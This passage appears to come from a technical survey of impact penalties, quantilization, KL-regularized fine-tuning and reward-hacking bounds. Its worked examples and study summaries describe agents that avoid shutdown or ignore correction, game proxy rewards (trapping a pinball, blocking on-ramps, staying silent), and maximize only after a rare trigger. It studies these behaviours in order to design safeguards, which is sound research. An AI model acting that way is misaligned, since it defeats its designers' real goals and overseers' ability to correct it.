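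Two more changes bring the reward closer to the form of AUP, and neither affects which policy is best. Divide the bracket by 1 − p, then subtract the option term that the agent would have had at the same step if it had done nothing from the start. The agent can't influence that amount. The result is

R̄(sᵢ) − p/(1 − p) × [V_D(sᵢ∅) − V_D(sᵢ)]

where sᵢ∅ is the state at step i if the agent never acts. In random worlds, the formula uses the average over the states that might result. The weight p/(1 − p), the odds of getting an answer at any given step, has the role of AUP's λ.

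With γ = 0.99, permanently losing one unit of true reward per step costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in attainable utility. If that is the average loss over the goals in D, the agent pays the following penalty at every step until the answer comes:

| Chance p | Average wait | Penalty per step | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.1 | 0.989 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 1.0 | 0.980 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 11.1 | 0.891 |

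An agent that could gain 0.5 per step by causing this loss would do so at p = 0.001 and refuse at p = 0.01. The penalty is small when the answer is far off because the agent discounts whatever happens after the answer arrives. Of the 100 units lost, about 9 come after the answer when p = 0.001, and about 92 when p = 0.1.

The weight shrinks to 0 as p approaches 0, consistent with Turner's theorem that an assistant facing an endless wait can do no better than maximize R̄. In one passage of the thesis, Turner mistakenly reverses this relationship, writing that the weight grows without limit, and concludes that AUP becomes more conservative when correction will come later.

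The formula also differs from AUP in that its bracket has no absolute value, so an assistant that makes itself more capable than the baseline earns a bonus, while AUP would penalize it. The choice of baseline has no effect in the game, whereas in AUP it determined which gridworlds the agent passed. Turner and colleagues say that they have not derived AUP, or any other existing penalty, as a solution to the game. The game supports AUP's aim of keeping goals attainable, but it gives no reason to penalize gains, because it leaves out the off-switch that motivated that penalty.

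### Should the penalty fade as the agent learns?

If the agent becomes certain of its goal, D contains a single reward function R. Then R̄ is R, V_D is V_R, and the best policy is the best policy for R. Even a large weight p/(1 − p) now protects only the goal the agent is already pursuing, so large and irreversible changes that serve that goal carry no extra penalty.

So the impact penalty should shrink as the agent learns its values, even if λ stays the same, because fewer goals remain worth protecting. AUP doesn't adjust in this way if its random auxiliary rewards stay fixed. It would keep penalizing the agent for harming goals that everyone had ruled out. To match the game, designers would have to replace those rewards with samples from the agent's current beliefs about its goal.

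The marsh from the earlier example shows how the fading works. Draining it is worth +10 if the marsh doesn't matter and −20 if it does, with γ = 0.9. Let q be the probability that it doesn't matter, and suppose the agent has a 0.1 probability of learning the answer in each later period. Draining now is worth 30q − 20, and waiting for the answer is worth about 4.7q. At q = 0.7, waiting is worth 3.3 and draining is worth 1. At q = 0.8, waiting is worth 3.8 and draining is worth 4. The agent stops waiting once q passes roughly 0.79, when there is still about a one-in-five chance that the marsh matters. If the probability of learning the answer were 0.5 per period, the agent would wait until q reached about 0.92.

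The agent can also stop hedging for a bad reason. At q = 0.7, it drains the marsh if p is below about 0.0185, which means an average wait of more than 54 periods. It does this only because an answer is unlikely to come soon, without having learned anything about the marsh. That follows from maximizing expected reward, but designers might not want an agent to become bolder because its overseers are slow. They could avoid this by using a fixed value of p in the penalty, though the agent would then sometimes wait needlessly.

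### A test on a thousand random goals

Turner and colleagues used the game to score AUP in two of the earlier gridworlds: Options, where the agent can wedge a crate into a corner, and Damage, where it can bump into a person. An AUP agent and a plain agent trained only on the task reward each acted for ten steps. The researchers then revealed a "true" reward that neither agent had seen and calculated the most that each could still collect. An agent's score was its reward from the first ten steps plus this discounted amount. The AUP agent had 20 random auxiliary rewards, with λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.996.

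The researchers tried 1,000 random rewards, each giving every state a number between 0 and 1. They also tried the designers' intended goal and its exact opposite. The intended goal gives 1 for being at the destination and subtracts 2 for the side effect.

| AUP's score minus the plain agent's | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of random goals on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Mean difference, random goals | 15.59 | 1.22 |
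| Median difference, random goals | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Difference on the intended goal | +472 | +495 |
| Difference on the opposite goal | −2 | −20 |

For scale, an agent can collect at most 250 from one of the random goals. In Options, AUP had a moderate advantage. In Damage, it did no better than the plain agent on a typical random goal, and the researchers don't know why. Its mean advantage there was slightly positive because it occasionally did much better.

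The figures for the intended goal are large because the plain agent can't undo the side effect, and losing 2 on every later step adds up to 500 at this discount factor. On the opposite goal, which rewards the side effect, the AUP agent loses very little, since it can still cause the side effect once it learns that somebody wants it. The agent can push a crate into the corner later but can't get it back out, so avoiding the side effect by mistake loses less than causing it by mistake.

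The test provides less evidence about the exact form of the penalty. In an additional run, the researchers removed the absolute value from AUP's formula, so that it penalized the agent for gains in average attainable utility and rewarded it for losses. The game implies the opposite penalty, yet the agent ended up with the same policies in both gridworlds. The researchers also chose the goals used to evaluate AUP, and the worlds were small enough to calculate every outcome exactly.

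### Future tasks and the temptation to interfere

Two years earlier, Krakovna and colleagues had derived their future-task reward from a similar game. At every step, the present task ends with probability 1 − γ, and an unknown new one begins from the state the agent has left. Each possible future task i has probability F(i) and gives a reward of 1 for reaching a particular goal state. If the agent needs n steps to get there, the task is worth γⁿ. The agent receives an extra reward proportional to the average value of these tasks. The researchers scaled this extra reward by the largest factor that still let the agent finish its present task.

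This reward encourages the agent to meddle, as in the previous section's example of a customer and a dish of sushi. Krakovna and colleagues define the problem by considering an agent that receives only the extra reward, with no task reward. The agent has an *interference incentive* if some policy earns more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. With no task to do, the agent has no legitimate reason to depart from the baseline.

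Their example has two states. In one the sushi is on the belt, and in the other the customer has eaten it. If the agent does nothing, the customer eats the sushi on the next step, and nobody can bring it back. If the agent holds on to the sushi, both states remain reachable. Call the probability that the future task needs uneaten sushi F(0) and the probability that it needs eaten sushi F(1). Apart from a common starting amount and scale, the extra reward is worth

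- γF(1) if the agent leaves the customer alone
- γ[F(0) + γF(1)] if it keeps the sushi from the customer.

The agent interferes whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ = 0.99 and equally likely tasks, interfering is worth 0.985, compared with 0.495 for leaving the customer alone.

The remedy is the imaginary reference agent from the previous section, which follows the baseline during the present task. In a world without chance events, each future task is then worth the smaller of the two agents' values. In the example, the reference agent has let the customer eat the sushi, so it can never reach the state with uneaten sushi, and the real agent gets no credit for being able to reach it. Leaving the customer alone is still worth 0.495, but interfering is now worth 0.490, because the real agent would need an extra step to reach the state with eaten sushi.

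The general proof works the same way. For every future task, the agent's credit is at most what the reference agent could achieve. An agent that follows the baseline gets exactly that amount, so no other policy can earn more of the extra reward.

Subtracting a baseline alone wouldn't have this effect. In the delayed specification game the subtracted amount is a constant, so an assistant with the same goals in its distribution D would still take the sushi. The only safeguard is that D might include the customer's interest in eating. The filter works even if D leaves that interest out, but it also removes any credit for preserving options that would have disappeared by default, including ones people would have liked to keep.

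The proof doesn't cover worlds with chance events. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. To do both, it has to compare its own world with one in which the same accidents happen. A simulator can arrange this by reusing random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how an agent could do it in the real world.

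They recommend starting the reference agent at the beginning of the episode rather than from the real agent's latest state. In the open-door example from the previous section, the reference agent's vase then survives, so the real agent has to close the door to get full credit.

This choice brings back offsetting in the conveyor belt example. Krakovna and colleagues suggest preventing it through the task reward. Designers could reward the agent for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of once for rescuing it. They would have to specify which results of the task should last, but that is easier than listing everything the agent shouldn't disturb.

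### Learning in stages

In the delayed specification game, the assistant learns its whole goal in a single step. Real instructions usually arrive in pieces, and the agent may have to decide when to ask for them. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, point out that impact penalties discourage any plan with a large effect, even if the agent could carry out part of it safely and then ask. They remove the penalty from the reward and apply it when the agent chooses each action. The agent plans without the penalty, then at each step picks the action with the highest Q-value after subtracting λ times the average loss of attainable utility over its candidate rewards. It can therefore start an ambitious plan and stop just before the step that would close off an option.

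The test takes place in a gridworld kitchen. The agent can turn flour into dough, and dough into either cake or avocado toast. Pasta requires flour, so making dough rules it out. None of these steps is reversible. If one source of evidence indicates that a person wants cake and another indicates toast, the agent should make dough and stop. A conventional penalty might keep it from making the dough, even though the dough is useful either way. If both sources indicate cake, the agent should bake the cake, even though it can then no longer make pasta.

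The right behaviour depends on how far the agent trusts its evidence. In one experiment, one source strongly favoured cake, the other toast, and both gave pasta a small positive value. If at least one source is right about the meal, the agent should make dough. If both could be wrong about their favourite, pasta might be the best meal and the agent should leave the flour alone. Methods that allowed for this preserved the flour, and the others made dough. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that no single way of combining the evidence can be best in both cases. The agent therefore stops hedging sooner when it takes its evidence at face value, which is also when mistakes in the evidence do the most damage. The experiments tested whether the agent stopped at the right point, but none went on to give it an answer and have it continue.

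*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models repeated correction. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the robot's proxy reward can include only some of them. Under fairly general conditions, a robot that keeps optimizing a fixed proxy eventually makes people worse off than they were when it started.

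One of their examples is a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total value of 16, and none can fall below 0. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and drives the other two to 0, which reduces the total to 14.1. If the system has to hold diversity and well-being at 7, it does no damage but has no resources left to improve anything.

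People can also change the proxy between rounds while the robot holds every unmentioned attribute fixed. If one proxy mentions revenue and diversity, the robot moves both to 5. If the next mentions engagement and well-being, the robot moves those to 5 as well, and the total reaches 20, the highest possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this combination reaches an optimum in general, provided that each new proxy includes the attributes for which a small shift of resources would gain the most and lose the least. They obtain no such guarantee for an impact limit alone or for repeated correction alone.

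In this model, limiting impact and learning values complement each other. The limit keeps each round safe even though the proxy is incomplete, and the corrections allow large changes over many rounds. The proof requires that the robot can hold fixed even attributes nobody has mentioned, which is the unsolved part of impact measurement. It also requires that people know which attributes matter most at each stage and that the robot doesn't interfere with their corrections.

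### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

The assistant in the game begins with the correct distribution D, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is hard to specify in practice. If the agent in the marsh example gives no weight to the possibility that the marsh matters, it drains the marsh at once, and a later announcement can't restore it. The experiments in *Conservative Agency* showed that random auxiliary rewards can protect a correct reward that isn't among them, so they offer some protection against this kind of error. This is a reason for designers to keep some random goals in the penalty after the agent is confident, even though the agent in the game would drop them.

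A wrong model can also make an agent ignore corrections. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined an agent that infers a person's values from the orders it receives. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person values. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that leads the agent to value the bad outcome at +54. The faulty agent rates the risky action higher whatever the person values, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of cases the result is a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No strategy by the person can make up for that, since they can gain at most 2.

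Giving the person a shutdown command doesn't help if the agent treats the command as more evidence about values, because no such evidence affects its decisions. If the programmers instead program the agent to obey the command, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. But if the agent can avoid the place where the command works, the faulty version will avoid it, and the person will again lose on average. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can check, rather than on all of the agent's beliefs being right.

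### When keeping options open means resisting correction

The game also assumes that the assistant can't affect when the announcement comes, but a real agent might be able to. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent which maximizes its own POWER may stop people from correcting it, or may move too far away for them to reach it. Turner's thesis proves that in many environments where shutdown is possible, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. An option term that averages over many goals can create the same incentive.

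Even an agent trying to learn its true reward has this problem if it expects people to shut it down rather than give it a better goal. AUP's penalty for gains partly counteracts this, but the task reward can outweigh the penalty.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks the aims instead. Deference to people comes first, followed by keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, limiting impact and finally doing the task. The impact limit is a version of AUP for an agent that can't see the whole state of the world, and it compares the agent's beliefs before and after an action. The weights on the aims are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify violating an aim ranked above it. As in Armstrong and Levinstein's objective, this works only because the task reward has an upper bound.

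Nayebi proves that no ordinary reward, added up over time, can satisfy all the standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment where an agent can switch itself off, tamper with its reward or reach disasters that its proxy reward favours. In a one-round game, an agent that follows the best policy for the ranked aims always waits for the person's decision and leaves the off switch working. Nayebi also shows that an agent can accept every correction and still do harm on average. The proof of a guaranteed benefit assumes that the person switches the agent off whenever that would be better than letting it continue.

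*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead converts a given goal into one that accepts updates. The paper proves that, under a stated condition, an agent with the converted goal can still do the original task as well as before. The delayed specification game assumes that people can still announce the true reward when they are ready to, and either approach would supply that ability.

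## A quantilizer that picks among the better ordinary plans

A quantilizer, unlike the assistant in the delayed specification game, does not need information about which goals it might later receive. Its designers give it a proxy reward and a *base distribution*, which describes the ordinary plans for a task, often human ones, and how likely each plan is. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the plans by proxy reward and picks at random from the best fraction q.

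### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse owner asks an agent to cut the electricity bill, and the proxy reward is the percentage saved. The base distribution is what managers of similar warehouses do. One manager in a hundred switches off the ventilation, which saves the most but lets fumes build up. The owner forgot to mention fumes and would count the harm as a loss of 100.

| Plan | Saving | Managers (q = 1) | q = 0.3 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
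|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the ventilation | 30 | 1% | 3.3% | 10% | 100% |
| Replace old motors | 15 | 9% | 30% | 90% | 0 |
| Lower the heating | 8 | 20% | 66.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Turn off lights at night | 5 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average saving | | 4.75 | 10.8 | 16.5 | 30 |
| Average hidden cost | | 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 100 |
| Average true reward | | 3.75 | 7.5 | 6.5 | −70 |

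For q = 0.1, the agent starts with the highest-ranked plan and works down until the managers' shares add up to 10%. It includes the ventilation plan (1%) and the motors (9%), then divides their shares by 0.1 to get probabilities of 10% and 90%. If a plan's share would take the total past the cutoff, the agent counts only the part that fits. At q = 1 the agent imitates the managers, and at q = 0.01 it acts like a maximizer.

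The agent can draw 1,000 plans from the base distribution, rank them and pick one of the top 100 at random, so it doesn't need a complete list of plans. This takes a lot of computation when q is very small.

### The bound on hidden cost

The *hidden cost* c(a) of a plan a is the amount by which the proxy reward overstates the true reward. Assume for now that it is never negative. If D(a) is the plan's probability in the base distribution and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it, then

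Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan a

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The first line holds because the quantilizer gives each plan either its base probability divided by q or something smaller. Multiplying by c(a) and summing over all plans gives the second line. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. In the warehouse, the cost reaches the 1/q limit because the only harmful plan also has the highest proxy reward.

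If one ordinary plan in 1,000 is disastrous, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 1% chance of picking a disastrous plan. Over 100 choices, the expected number of disasters is at most 1. If each choice independently carries the full 1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the most proxy reward of any selection rule that keeps the expected hidden cost within 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be. All the cost might fall on a single plan, so such a rule must not make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A quantilizer maximizes proxy reward under that cap by raising the probabilities of the best plans to the cap and dropping the other plans.

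*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates this as a guarantee about true reward. If the average hidden cost of the base distribution is at most k, the quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. To calculate this guarantee for every q, the warehouse owner would need to know only that k = 1, not which plan is dangerous. The guaranteed minimum is highest at q = 0.3.

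The guarantee applies to a single choice. It holds only if the agent stays within the base distribution, because a plan that nobody ever uses could do any amount of hidden harm.

Value learning would help a quantilizer. If corrections to the proxy reward halved k, the designers could halve q and keep the same bound on hidden cost.

### Trusting ordinary behavior instead of measuring impact

Unlike an impact penalty, a quantilizer doesn't need a measure of change or a baseline to compare against, but its designers have to trust its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that designers can trust a class of actions in this way without trusting any individual action in it.

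The two hedges therefore protect against different harms. Suppose 30% of landowners drain their marshes, and draining has the highest proxy reward. A 0.3-quantilizer drains the marsh every time. The bound still holds, but it is 30% divided by 0.3, or 100%, so it gives no protection against a harm this common. An AUP agent would count the lost options and might leave the marsh alone. But a quantilizer can make a large change that people make routinely, such as harvesting a field, even where a penalty would discourage it.

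MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper also describes *targeted-impact* quantilization, in which designers specify a domain where the agent must have low impact and allow it larger effects elsewhere. The warehouse owner might require the agent to keep its effects on the air and the staff ordinary while it looks for much better motors. This could capture more of the benefits of maximization without a proportional increase in harm. But the owner has to know which domains to protect, and this one had not thought about the air.

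Quantilization formalizes *satisficing*, which means accepting a plan that is good enough. A common objection to satisficing is that the agent might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result. The quantilizer's bound limits how often this can happen. If one ordinary plan in a million involves building a maximizer, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses such a plan at most one time in 100,000. This protection weakens if people routinely hand their work to optimizers.

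The same reasoning applies to seizing resources, provided that people seldom do it. Random choice alone is not enough. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyzes, but it uses a base distribution that makes every outcome equally likely and so does not reflect people's reluctance to seize power.

### Carey's three tests

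Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that an optimizer could exploit.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time plus distance traveled | Leaned forward and fell over |
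| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a charge for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

For each quantilizer, Carey selected the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learner trained to maximize the proxy.

The quantilizers got more true reward than the optimizers in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, while those with larger q did only a little better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

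Carey had expected the best results in Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks where Taylor's guarantee applies. But the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, while these networks learned from a limited sample and only approximated the intended distribution. The best 1% of 380 games is only about four games to learn from. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't even produce a clear increase in proxy reward.

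### When the proxy misses benefits

The bound assumes that the proxy never understates the true reward. Carey extended it to cases where the proxy understates the reward by a limited amount, and also worked out what happens without such a limit:

- If the proxy can overstate the true reward by any amount but understate it only to a limited extent, a quantilizer has the best guarantee.
- If the overstatement is limited but the understatement is not, either pure imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee.
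- If neither is limited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

Suppose that half of all ordinary plans prevent a fire that would do 100 units of damage, and the other half cause one. People who follow these plans break even on average. If the plans that cause fires have slightly higher proxy rewards, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only those and loses 100 every time, because it discards the plans whose benefits balanced the harm.

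According to MIRI, Taylor acknowledged that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This could be common if everyday choices have large effects in the distant future. A person's harmful and beneficial effects might roughly cancel out, but a quantilizer's might not.

### Many choices in a row

A quantilizer can also do badly when it makes repeated choices. If it quantilizes each of n steps separately, a particular sequence of steps can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For 100 steps with q = 0.5, that is about 10³⁰ times.

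This matters only if the harm depends on the combination of steps. If the hidden harms of the steps add up, the expected total is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Taylor gave an example in which they don't add up. A program buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1. After a million minutes, the computer runs the record as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but together the trades could encode a dangerous AI.

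Designers can avoid this by quantilizing once over complete plans, but then the agent gains much less. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and the proxy reward of each step follows an independent bell curve. Choosing from the best tenth of complete plans raises the average reward per step by about 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 when choosing from the best tenth at every step.

### A short program that maximizes

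Critics have argued that a quantilizer over a vast space of strategies is equivalent to a maximizer with limited instruction length. Suppose the base distribution consists of random computer programs, with each n-bit program having a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. One fairly short program searches for the strategy with the highest proxy reward and carries it out. Once q is smaller than that program's probability, the top fraction q may consist almost entirely of such programs.

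For q = 0.01, the equivalent instructions are less than 7 bits long, which is too short to describe a search. The objection therefore applies mainly when q is extremely small, or when the base distribution makes such a search likely. Designers might want a tiny q to get results that people rarely achieve, such as a scientific discovery.

The wiki entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. In a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem. Risk-averse agents can still maximize expected utility, with each additional gain counting for less, so ordinary decision theory already covers them.

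### Language models that stay near a base model

Some methods for improving language models resemble quantilization. Developers start with a *base model*, a network trained to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning to increase a proxy reward, often a learned model of human preferences, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model.

The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the new model and its probability under the base model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that training with this penalty amounts to updating the base model's beliefs, with the reward as evidence. Without the penalty, the model collapses onto a narrow set of outputs.

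With a penalty of weight β, the ideal result multiplies each output's base probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Unlike a quantilizer, which multiplies any output's probability by at most 1/q, this method has no fixed cap. In the warehouse with β = 6, the agent saves 15.9 on average, slightly less than the 0.1-quantilizer's 16.5, but it switches off the ventilation 34% of the time instead of 10%.

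A 0.1-quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Limiting an agent's KL divergence to 2.3 nats doesn't give the same protection, because the agent could still raise the probability of one disastrous output from one in a million to one in five. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise it only to one in 100,000.

*Best-of-n sampling* is closer to quantilization. The system draws n outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return only an output it drew, so no output becomes more than n times as likely as under the base model. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap. In the warehouse, best-of-10 switches off the ventilation 9.6% of the time and saves 13.9 on average.

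Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an upper bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence of best-of-n, or about 1.4 nats for ten samples. Wahi also warns that distance alone doesn't determine how much damage optimization does. A small shift toward a serious error in the proxy can do more harm than a large shift to where the proxy is accurate.

Editing a model's instructions is another way to optimize a score, and limiting the edit's length doesn't limit how much the behavior changes. In a case Wahi reports, a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of an AI judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge rewarded, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

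### How hard to optimize

In the warehouse, the true reward under best-of-n rises from 3.75 with one sample to 6.2 with four. It then falls to 4.3 with ten and about −39 with a hundred, even though the average saving keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a condition for finding such a turning point. The condition uses the true reward, so designers need some independent measurement of what they care about to apply it.

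A proxy that always overstates the true reward by the same amount has no turning point, so more samples do no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on how often very large gaps between the proxy and the true goal occur. Strong optimization of the proxy is more likely to backfire if such gaps are relatively common.

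Additional samples also bring diminishing benefits. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyzes a model in which the true quality of outputs follows a bell curve. In this model, even a perfect judge choosing among n outputs can gain at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises this limit from 3.0 to 4.3, but the maximum factor by which selection can increase the probability of a bad output grows a hundredfold. The paper proposes pessimistic selection, which is more cautious about outputs whose scores may be unreliable.

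All these methods also depend on the base model being able to produce good outputs. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) compares best-of-n with a more skilled policy. If most of the skilled policy's answers are at most M times rarer in the base model, then about 2M ln(1/ε) samples bring best-of-n within ε of the skilled policy's reward, apart from a loss on the answers that are rarer than this. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this takes about 920 samples. The paper also proves that best-of-n can fail without such coverage.

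Training can destroy this coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a task where best-of-n finds an optimal answer after a small, fixed number of samples. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, needs exponentially many training steps because it stops producing the good answers during training. In this case, staying close to the base model helps the agent learn.

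Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a broader case for limited optimization. They consider an agent that maximizes a fixed proxy reward based only on outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Simple or random behavior is safe. For example, if a coding agent for an energy grid acted at random, it would be unlikely to write even one change the engineers accepted.

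Marklund and colleagues also prove that the right limit on the agent's capability can prevent the catastrophe and still produce valuable results. Choosing a quantilizer's q is one way to set such a limit. Their result suggests that learning more about values can't fully replace a limit if the designers have to commit to a proxy in advance.

### When the base is only an imitation

A base model only imitates the people who wrote its training text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how this weakens the protection that a KL penalty provides. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out everything that people would never do, so it gives some of those actions a small probability. An agent seeking reward can then make them much more likely. Quantilizers have the same weakness. If people never take an action but the imitator gives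 it a probability of 1 in 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer might take it 1 time in 100.

The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behavior and favors those with short programs. Some of these explanations predict normal human behavior until a particular event happens and reward-maximizing behavior afterward. If the event has never happened, past data can't distinguish these explanations from the ordinary ones. The agent can wait for the event and then maximize its reward.

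The KL divergence this requires depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the reward, not on how differently people would have acted. More training data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but the safe budget grows extremely slowly. This makes the objection about short programs more precise, and it applies even when the imitator is trained only on human data.

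Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, with Mixtral as the student, and received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing, which was a reliable strategy because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent could switch to silence early in the conversation, and staying silent used few additional nats. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. As the judge, GPT-3.5 chose the original model over the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent in 84.7%.

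Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would contain a teacher who kept saying nothing to the student, so the agent was probably further from the people in the training data than from the model that imitated them. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't make silence less frequent, so a small average divergence per word can be misleading. The researchers acknowledge that their systems were too weak to test the full theorem.

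Other measures of distance can be worse. A limit on total variation distance caps the total probability an agent can move between actions. If the limit is 10%, the agent can move 10% of the probability to the action with the highest proxy reward, however rare that action is under the base policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under this kind of limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

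The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If the correct model is among them, an action the person would never take gets a probability of zero. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the actual person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

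### Measuring distance by where the agent ends up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines *reward hacking* relative to a base policy. In this definition, a proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimizes such a proxy and gets less true reward than the base policy does.

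One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. An agent that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, which keeps the highway clear and leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy. With both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy,

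gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the average ratio of the new policy's probability to the base policy's, taken over the new policy's behavior, minus 1. For a q-quantilizer that makes one choice, this is about 1/q − 1. Suppose the proxy rewards follow a bell curve and r = 0.9. A 0.1-quantilizer gains 1.75 standard deviations of proxy reward, so the theorem guarantees a gain of about 0.5 standard deviations of true reward. With q = 0.01, the proxy gain is 2.67, but the term subtracted from it is 4.34, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

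For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend measuring this divergence over the *occupancy measure*, which is how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty is based only on the agent's choice in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

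They tested the penalties in five environments. In the language model test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and the two ways of measuring distance were equivalent. The table gives the median true reward for each penalty at the best strength tried, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
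| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy in all five environments. With the chi-squared penalty on occupancy, it did better than the base policy in all five, while the KL penalty on actions made essentially no difference in the pandemic and glucose simulations. Designers who can't measure the true reward would find it harder to choose the penalty's strength. They could calculate a suggested value from the theorem, but only with an estimate of r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework with a method designed for the worst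 case.

In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political consequences of some decisions. Without a penalty, the agent's true reward collapsed to −29.57. The best result with any of the penalties was −10.24, while an agent trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65. The penalties kept the agent near a base policy that scored −12.26, and the best result achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement over that policy.

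## A cautious learner that falls back on a human mentor

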